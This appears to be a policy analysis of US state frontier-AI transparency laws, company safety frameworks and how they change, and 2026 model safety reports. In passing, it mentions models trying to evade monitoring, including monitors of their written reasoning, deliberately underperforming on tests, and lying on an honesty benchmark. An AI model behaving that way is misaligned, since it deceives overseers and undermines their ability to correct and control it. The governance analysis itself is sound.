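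The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. It applies wherever the company makes the statement, so moving a frank sentence from the system card to a blog post would not reduce the legal risk.

The ban does not cover statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The committee lists this exemption among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption weakens the ban, but it might also lead to franker reports. A developer that carefully reports a score that later turns out to be wrong has not broken the law, so its lawyers have less reason to delete scores.

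A large developer must also publish a framework and comply with it, and the Act has no such exception for a company that breaks a commitment in good faith. If Harrow promises that three outside laboratories will repeat every biology test and one of them drops out, Harrow has violated the Act. It almost certainly wouldn't have violated the Act if it had promised only to involve outside experts "where appropriate". Developers therefore probably have a stronger incentive to write vague frameworks than vague reports. Vague frameworks also lead to thin reports, because a developer has to summarise only the risk assessments it conducted under its framework. A developer can limit its legal exposure by writing a compliance framework that promises less than its voluntary policy.

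Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act does not define the term.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is about 0.2% of that revenue, compared with up to 3% of turnover under the EU AI Act. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that published nothing would break the law but would not face a fine under it.

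The Attorney General also needs a way to discover violations. The Act protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents when they report violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. Such an employee could reveal that a company left an alarming test result out of its transparency report. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, which therefore do not cover outside testers working under contract.

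### Confidential summaries of internal use

A company does not need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these risk assessments public. Under the final Act, nobody can obtain the summaries with a public records request, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know. The office will publish an annual report from 2027, but the Act only requires it to include anonymised information about serious incidents. The public may therefore never learn anything from the internal-use summaries.

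The Act specifies even less about the contents of these quarterly summaries than about those of public reports. Harrow could write, "From January to March we assessed the risks of using our models internally and judged them acceptable." A more useful summary would explain what work the models do, which systems they can change, how often they tried to get around monitoring, and what changed since the previous quarter. The office could ask for these details, but the Act does not expressly empower it to require them. If Harrow assessed nothing in a quarter, it might have nothing to send, unless its own framework required an assessment.

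New York and Illinois have the same three-month default, but a developer needs the regulator's agreement to use another schedule. New York's regulator may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. The California and Illinois provisions on sharing mention incident reports but not these summaries. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Officials could then check whether a company gives each state the same account.

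### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act closely tracks California's law. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed a third law in July 2026.

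The comparison below relies mainly on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the engrossed version, which predates final passage. Information on the New York penalties comes from BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, and information on the Illinois penalties comes from *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

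| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Report contents | Seven facts, plus four summaries from large developers | Same | Same, with the summaries in a machine-readable format |
| Report deadline | By release | By release | By release |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
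| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

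The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk. All three let developers use a system card as the transparency report.

New York's requirement for detail could rule out some of the vaguest frameworks, although it does not apply to reports on individual models. A more important difference is that New York's regulator can add reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. For instance, it could ask every large developer to publish its thresholds and scores in a standard table, without a new law. Large developers also pay assessments to cover administrative costs, so the regulator should have some money for this work.

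Illinois's bill would require machine-readable summaries, which researchers could collect automatically from every company, but it doesn't specify what data the summaries must contain. Harrow could comply by putting its 36 words in a suitable file. A program could then collect the sentence about Alder's results from Harrow's website, but not the 74% figure.

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the premises.

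The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature. The developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a law firm's account of the law as signed, confirms the main points. Under the engrossed text, the state can request the report, but that copy is also subject to redactions.

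Unlike readers of the published report, auditors can compare a published result with the underlying records and check whether the developer ran every test that its framework promised. They also audit compliance with the ban on misleading statements, so they could object to a summary that is literally true but leaves out an alarming result.

Audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. Auditors do not have to judge whether the framework is any good. Harrow's auditor would check that the company applied its 80% threshold, but would not have to ask whether 60% would have been safer. A company with a vague framework would also get a clean audit more easily than one that had promised a great deal.

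An annual audit is also slow. If Harrow releases a model in February 2028 and receives its audit report in November, it might publish the findings in December, ten months after customers started using the model. Audits should still improve later reports, because staff will know that someone will check them.

### One report for three states

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because frontier model developers will operate in those states and nationwide. This is right for a single company such as Harrow, which can satisfy all three laws by writing one report and putting the summaries in a machine-readable file.

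Reports from different companies are harder to compare because, as under the EU code, each company chooses its own tests and thresholds. Suppose a rival called Pike Systems reports that its model answered 31% of the questions in a virology exam correctly, against a threshold of 50%. Harrow reports that its model completed 74% of the steps in a virus-growing test, against a threshold of 80%. Both figures appear under "results", but a reader cannot tell from them which model gives more dangerous help.

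Further state laws may reduce even this much agreement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules, finds that the states already disagree on key definitions and scope. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, worries in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* about what happens if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions, and suggests tying the meaning of "frontier" to national and international standards. It also thinks the real test of SB 53 is whether its reports reveal meaningful patterns in how models behave or turn into routine filings and checklists.

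### Federal preemption

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In November 2026, Congress was still debating its options. The main dispute is whether a federal law should replace state rules altogether or set a minimum that states can exceed.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the updated FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan would set a federal floor. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, argues that federal law should fully preempt state laws because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. In a later Cato piece, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want heavier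 regulation but notes that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

As a third route, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the substance of the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan's most important requirements, including comparable transparency reports, depend on prerequisites that OpenAI did not state. As the invented reports from Harrow and Pike illustrate, somebody would have to choose the tests before companies could publish comparable results, even if Congress ordered them to.

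Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) opposes adopting California's law nationally, mainly because it has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. If Congress copied SB 53 and preempted the other states' laws, Illinois would lose its audits, and New York's regulator would lose its power to add requirements.

The Illinois bill would let developers comply with the state Act by following a federal law, but only if that law requires equivalent independent audits. California and New York allow federal compliance to substitute for state compliance only for incident reporting. None of these conditions would stop Congress from preempting the state laws.

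### The argument for flexible rules

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defence of California's approach. It argues that lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective rules, but that waiting for better evidence may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The law relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

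In *Regulating the Frontier*, an American Enterprise Institute report, Bailey (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing tests into a statute. If SB 53 had named a particular biology test in 2025 and every new model now got nearly full marks, readers could easily compare the reports but could no longer use them to tell models apart.

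Critics reply that under flexible rules companies disclose what they intend to do but little about what they have done. This objection applies mainly to frameworks, because they state policy. A transparency report must include the results of completed assessments, and a broken commitment can bring a penalty. But Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that enforcement of SB 53 will rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Act gives no agency a right to inspect a company's tests. California therefore relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report, and Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

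The case for flexibility also depends more on detailed reports than the case for fixed rules does, because fixed rules would impose some safeguards even if nobody wrote a useful report. If the purpose of SB 53 is to teach lawmakers what to require later, they need to see thresholds, methods and scores. They could learn almost nothing from ten reports that state only that a model "did not reach any risk tier".

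New York's approach looks like the best of the three for making reports comparable, because its regulator can add requirements and so replace an outdated test without waiting for the legislature. But this will help only if the regulator uses that power, and the law does not take effect until January 2027.

California may also move away from relying on companies' own standards. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. If the baseline included common thresholds and tests, "did not reach any risk tier" would at least mean the same thing in Harrow's report as in Pike's.

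## Compliance frameworks written alongside voluntary safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to the new rules by writing a compliance framework and keeping their older safety policy as a voluntary one. Both documents describe how the company handles the same risks, but only the framework is legally binding, so readers can check whether the company promises less there.

### Anthropic's compliance framework and scaling policy

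Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since 2023. Early versions consisted mainly of commitments to add specified safeguards or pause if a model reached a dangerous capability. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it gave the RSP as an example of the practices the bill would formalise, and said that developers would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks".

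On 19 December 2025, Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, a binding document separate from the RSP. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by the model, and loss of control over it. The RSP would stay voluntary and describe what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. Anthropic also argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew.

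The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors changes to AI companies' policies, sees the arrangement as a way to minimise what the law can enforce. Gallagher writes in the group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the compliance framework is significantly thinner than the RSP because it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

Anthropic's provisions on security audits can be compared directly between its voluntary policy, the RSP, and its compliance framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, reproduces the texts. Until February 2026, the RSP said that Anthropic would develop plans to audit its security programme. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent validation of its threat models, tests on a sample of its controls, and periodic, broadly scoped attacks by renowned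 experts. Version 3.0 of the RSP dropped this passage. The nearest equivalent is now in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed".

The new verb is firmer because it describes current practice, whereas Anthropic had previously described only plans and expectations. But the binding text does not specify how broad the tests must be or how expert the testers must be, so a modest outside review each year would probably satisfy it.

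### OpenAI's two documents on cyberattacks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its voluntary Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, is still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework SB 53 requires and the public summary of a separate safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU code. The AI Office may therefore have details that the public lacks.

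| Cyberattack | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous level | "High": the model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Tier 2: nearly the same, described as help for small organisations |
| Most dangerous level | "Critical": it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Tier 3: nearly the same |
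| Safeguards tied to the level | A High model must have sufficient safeguards before release, including some against misalignment | None for any tier; OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" |
| Outside experts | Optional | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Changes | No legal duty to explain them | Changelog with justifications within 30 days |

OpenAI kept its thresholds almost unchanged when it moved them into a binding document, but it dropped the specific consequences of reaching them. The new framework includes a general rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. However, OpenAI does not specify which tier would make a risk unacceptable, and it decides whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its system cards for 2026 models do not report these tiers.

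One of the missing consequences had already caused a dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, notes that cyber capability is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Outside analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler considered the wording unambiguous.

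SB 53 was already in force at that point, and OpenAI published its compliance framework three months later without such a rule. This is what one would expect if companies avoid specific promises that others can enforce, though the timing does not prove that the dispute influenced the drafting.

The law also added subjects. OpenAI's binding framework has a section on harmful manipulation, such as election interference, a risk the EU code requires signatories to assess. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. Most of its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, though fairly concrete. For example, a tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its written reasoning.

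### Does legal force make companies promise less?

One argument is that a prudent drafter will promise less in a compliance framework than the company's engineers would have promised voluntarily, because the law requires the framework to contain very little and the state can punish the company for failing to do what it promises. Under OpenAI's framework, the legal department oversees updates and determines which ones are required, so the drafter there might be a lawyer.

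SB 53 makes compliance frameworks binding but not voluntary policies, though its ban on misleading statements applies to both. Anthropic would not violate SB 53 just by breaking a promise in its RSP, but it might if it falsely claimed to have kept the promise. OpenAI's compliance framework refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment, so a court might read the two documents together.

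The threat of punishment is the weakest part of the argument, at least in California. Gallagher doubts that a maximum fine of $1 million per violation deters a company such as Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year at the time. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. A company worried only about this fine would have little reason to redraft anything. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for the same company, which is a much better reason for caution. Private lawsuits and bad publicity after an official finding could also cost far more than the Californian fine.

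It is easier to show that the law requires little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and concluded that the Act provides merely "disclosure of intent".

It is less certain that legal caution makes these documents thin, because voluntary promises have become weaker too. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause whenever it could not meet its own safety standards. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it is ahead of its competitors and has clear evidence that none will soon catch up. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, so fear of a penalty for breaking it does not explain the change well.

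Anthropic's staff gave other reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher quotes both explanations, which concern the burden a company bears in keeping a promise, whether or not a regulator can enforce it.

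A longer voluntary policy may also be worth less than it looks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so the policy ultimately depends on trust. Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that the law would be firmer, setting a minimum that nobody could drop quietly.

The compliance framework's history supports that only in part. The law did not stop Anthropic from changing its minimum. Anthropic had published four versions by July 2026. In March, ten weeks after publishing the first, it revised the risk tiers in every category "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The revision is listed in the changelog, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the framework, so readers can't check whether the new tiers are stricter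 or looser.

There is better evidence against the fear that compliance documents will replace voluntary ones. Anthropic revised the RSP four more times between February and July 2026. The April revision let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic changed a threshold for automated AI research in its binding compliance framework to match the latest RSP, so at least in that case, the compliance document has so far followed the voluntary one.

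Gallagher also presents Dean Ball's case for leaving the contents to companies. Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, defends SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules on much the same grounds as Bailey, and adds that technologists should lead in setting standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't think companies should write the standards that auditors hold them to. Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to satisfy, so an auditor who asked whether the company had followed it would probably find that it had.

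Even if Ball is right about standards, that doesn't justify exempting a company's most detailed policy from the law. Legislators could require developers to submit whichever safety policy they actually use, without prescribing its contents, although companies might then make that policy less detailed too.

### Companies with one document for both purposes

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI appear to use more or less one framework as both voluntary safety policy and compliance document, since each has revised its existing framework without publishing a separate one for compliance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, tentatively welcomes Google's choice and considers the separate documents at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary.

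If legal force leads companies to write weaker documents, these single frameworks should have weakened since SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic's voluntary policy should have weakened less. Zhu counted the changes in each company's commitments, so we can compare the revisions completed in 2026.

| Revision in 2026 | Type of document | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | New commitments |
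|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April | Single | 16 | 6 (38%) | 11 |
| Meta, April | Single | 24 | 11 (46%) | 57 |
| Microsoft, February | Single | 13 | 9 (69%) | 8 |
| xAI, June | Single | 34 | 24 (71%) | 10 |
| Anthropic's RSP 3.0, February | Voluntary | 60 | 56 (93%) | 26 |

Across the four single documents, 57% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 93% in the voluntary policy, which is nearly the opposite of the prediction. Five revisions are too few to establish a pattern, and the count treats a minor procedural promise the same as a promise not to release a model. Still, given these figures, it is hard to blame the law for most of the weakening.

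Google's revision shows that a framework can become stronger under the new rules. Google added thresholds that apply earlier, to "significant" but not yet "severe" harm, and raised its security standard against insiders and well-funded attackers. The GovAI commentary still finds the new governance section thin because it does not identify who can block a release, and notes that Google will involve outside parties only "as needed".

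Meta's framework gained the most new commitments. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new framework as a more rigorous version of the original. But Meta also weakened the rule readers would probably care about most, changing its response to a model that reaches the high risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Legal influence is easiest to see at Microsoft. The company used to promise an explicit discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve. It now promises one at least every twelve months, the minimum frequency that SB 53 and the EU code require. Microsoft's changelog describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

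In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), updated two days before SB 53 took effect, kept the limit and stated that the document complied with the Act. Once the Act took effect, a similar release could have broken the law. The June 2026 version has no numerical limit. In it, xAI promises to apply "a systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk, with a margin of security, but does not publish the criteria.

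The examples of Microsoft and xAI give some support to the practice of keeping two documents. If lawyers are going to remove a number from the binding text, a company can at least keep it in a separate voluntary policy. This argument depends on companies keeping their voluntary policies strong, and Anthropic's RSP 3.0 casts doubt on whether they will.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. The law may therefore have done more to widen the range of subjects companies cover than to increase what they promise about each.

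### METR's template and shared wording

Companies that write to the same rules may also start to use the same wording. METR's public-domain template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is an obvious source to copy from. It mostly follows the EU code, and its November 2025 version marks which passages derive from the code, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

On cyberattacks, the template is more specific than OpenAI's framework. In the August 2025 draft, a model reaches the tier when it can solve hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and do so half of the time. Before developing such a model, the company must secure it well enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing the model, the company must check the identity of users who want the advanced hacking capabilities. METR warns that these safeguards may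 not be enough.

Neither OpenAI nor xAI adopted that tier, but some of the template's more general language appears in both companies' frameworks. All three documents define loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That phrase comes from the EU code, so its presence doesn't show that the companies used METR's text. OpenAI's definition of cyber risk also suggests that the company worked from the code, since it ends with a list of examples, including "exploit generation", that is in the code but not in METR's version. Shared definitions are useful because readers can be sure that two companies mean the same risk.

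The overlap between OpenAI and xAI is harder to excuse. OpenAI's framework of 28 May has two sentences on how the company weighs the risk that remains after safeguards. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), published 33 days later, contains the same two sentences, with 53 identical words in a row. xAI may have copied them from OpenAI, or both companies may have used another text.

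In one of the sentences, each company says it will review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework has such tiers for three of its four categories, but xAI's sections on assessing and reducing risk define none. OpenAI also says that when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, it considers extra evidence from expert testing, expert consultation and "resource-intensive third party evaluations". xAI's nearly identical sentence lists only expert testing. This is boilerplate in the strict sense, because xAI could use the text with only minor changes despite lacking the tiers the text refers to.

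### Changes that companies do not announce

Readers can hold a company to its framework only if they notice when the wording changes. Zhu tried to measure how often they could, collecting every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks and anything the developers published to explain their revisions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had at least two, and traced 710 commitments across them. A commitment was any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, with any verb from "must" to "may".

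A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope or threshold, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording with the same force does not count. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

There are three possible answers. Meta's changelog gives the old and new responses to a high-risk model, so Zhu counts that change as announced. Microsoft's line about "adjusting" its schedule names the subject but conceals the direction, so the change is partly announced. OpenAI once promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models, and its 2025 revision reduced this to an option. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change, which makes it silent. The study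 then calculates two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Eight pairs came with some explanation and contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%. The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no explanation for any revision. One of those revisions was in June 2026, after SB 53 had begun to require a justification for material modifications. Zhu leaves the xAI pairs out of both rates. Counting all 88 of their changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

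Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening when it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

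Weakenings were harder to spot than strengthenings. On the strict count, companies left 70% of weakenings unannounced or only partly announced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. Companies therefore seem about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but less likely to make the direction of the change clear. For example, Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels when it removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from one of them.

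Longer explanations did not help much. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of the RSP, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent or only partly announced. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates of such changes, though eight pairs are too few to be sure. The clearest format was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five RSP revisions, but not for version 3.0. In the redlined revision that Zhu checked, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries fully announced only three.

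In March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text without changing the version number. The new text narrowed the framework's coverage from models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that would exceed them.

The exact rates depend heavily on judgement. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. Zhu, who designed the rules and settled the disputed cases, was the only human coder. Agreement was high on whether a change was material and which direction it took, but lower on whether the company had announced it, where two of the models fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 32%, and a further review brought it to 30%. The strict rate moved only from 67% to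 64%, so it is safer to rely on. Zhu has released the data so that others can recode it, and stresses that a silent change is not evidence that a company intended to hide anything.

SB 53 requires a company to justify material modifications to its framework, and the EU code requires it to record how and why its framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement with a sentence like Anthropic's about its "evolving threat models". Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu would accept a redline as compliance, but acknowledges that it marks trivial and important edits alike and may not show whether a commitment became weaker.

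The proposal would add little work, because a company that has just revised a document already has both versions. But it would not require companies to promise more, and it might encourage some to promise less. Drafters who know that every future weakening will appear on a public list have one more reason to write "may" instead of "will" in the first version.

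## The reports published with models in 2026

Readers can use the system card published with a model to check whether the company did what it promised in its framework. SB 53 accepts a system card as the transparency report, so the law's effects should also be easiest to see in these cards.

### Reporting before the laws took effect

In the spring of 2025, even the largest developers sometimes released an important model without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". When the report appeared, an expert on AI governance criticised it as meagre.

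Google then told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, a critic of the card, thought this could be dangerous because a version adapted for coding, for instance, can behave very differently from the original model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

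Wan and colleagues measured disclosure that year more systematically in their transparency index. Its 100 indicators cover what went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use, and each has a definition and an example of an adequate disclosure. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted their own transparency reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with some help from AI agents.

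IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78 points. A middle group of seven, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Compared with 2024, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. The new indicators account for some of these declines, but they applied to all six companies, so the gap between Meta's decline and Google's is informative. Mistral's decline is harder to interpret because it did not submit a report in 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

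The index also provides some evidence that a standard form can get companies to disclose more. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in the second, in May 2024. The indicators were the same, but the researchers had started asking companies to submit reports on them instead of relying on what was already public. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and for three companies the new information made up about half of their points. They did this although no law required it. SB 53 does require companies to report, but it doesn't give them a common list of questions.

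The index has a serious limitation as a baseline for the new laws. Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing, and how people use their models after release, and a transparency report under SB 53 need not include much about any of these. Safety reports could therefore improve a great deal in 2026 without changing a company's score much. The index also found that signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. They had signed only months earlier, so the difference probably has more to do with the kind of company that signs than with any effect of the code.

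### Five reports from 2026

By the autumn of 2026, some of the same companies were publishing very long documents. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 had 319 pages, and its September card for Fable 5.1 had more than 200. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon had at least 92.

| Model | Date of report | Severe risks covered | One conclusion | Use of the binding framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
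| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February, the week of release | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" for the first two | OpenAI had not yet written a separate one |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, with the release | Several, including biology and cyberattacks | The version for general use needs extra safeguards | Card links to it |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, the day of release | Those in its voluntary framework, including cyberattacks | "Critical" for cyberattacks | Model not placed in its tiers |
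| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | October | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | No significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research | Model assessed against its capability levels |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 2026 | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, loss of control | Remaining risk "acceptable" | Model assessed under it |

Such comparisons go out of date quickly. On 18 November, Google announced another model, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents as a cheaper option for complex coding and analysis. The other three companies have also released newer models.

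The conclusions in the table can't be ranked. OpenAI's "High" is a level of capability, whereas Meta's "acceptable" is a judgement about the risk that remains after safeguards, so one model could receive both ratings. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also limits its judgement to the model's use within the Meta AI product. That judgement would not automatically apply if Meta later sold direct access to the model.

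The last column suggests one advantage of keeping a single framework. When Google or Meta applies its own policy to a model, it also applies the binding one. OpenAI has to assess a model separately under its own policy and its binding framework, or explain how one assessment can serve both.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is the easiest of the five to navigate. Google uses the same sequence of headings for cyberattacks and manipulation: overview, threat models, assessment against its capability levels, efforts to bring out the model's full ability, independent outside testing, and conclusions. The chapter on weapons is similar but also covers whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. Manipulation takes up 15 pages, and the main chapter on cyberattacks takes up seven. OpenAI's framework has no tiers for manipulation, so a reader comparing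 the two companies on that risk would have only Google's assessment.

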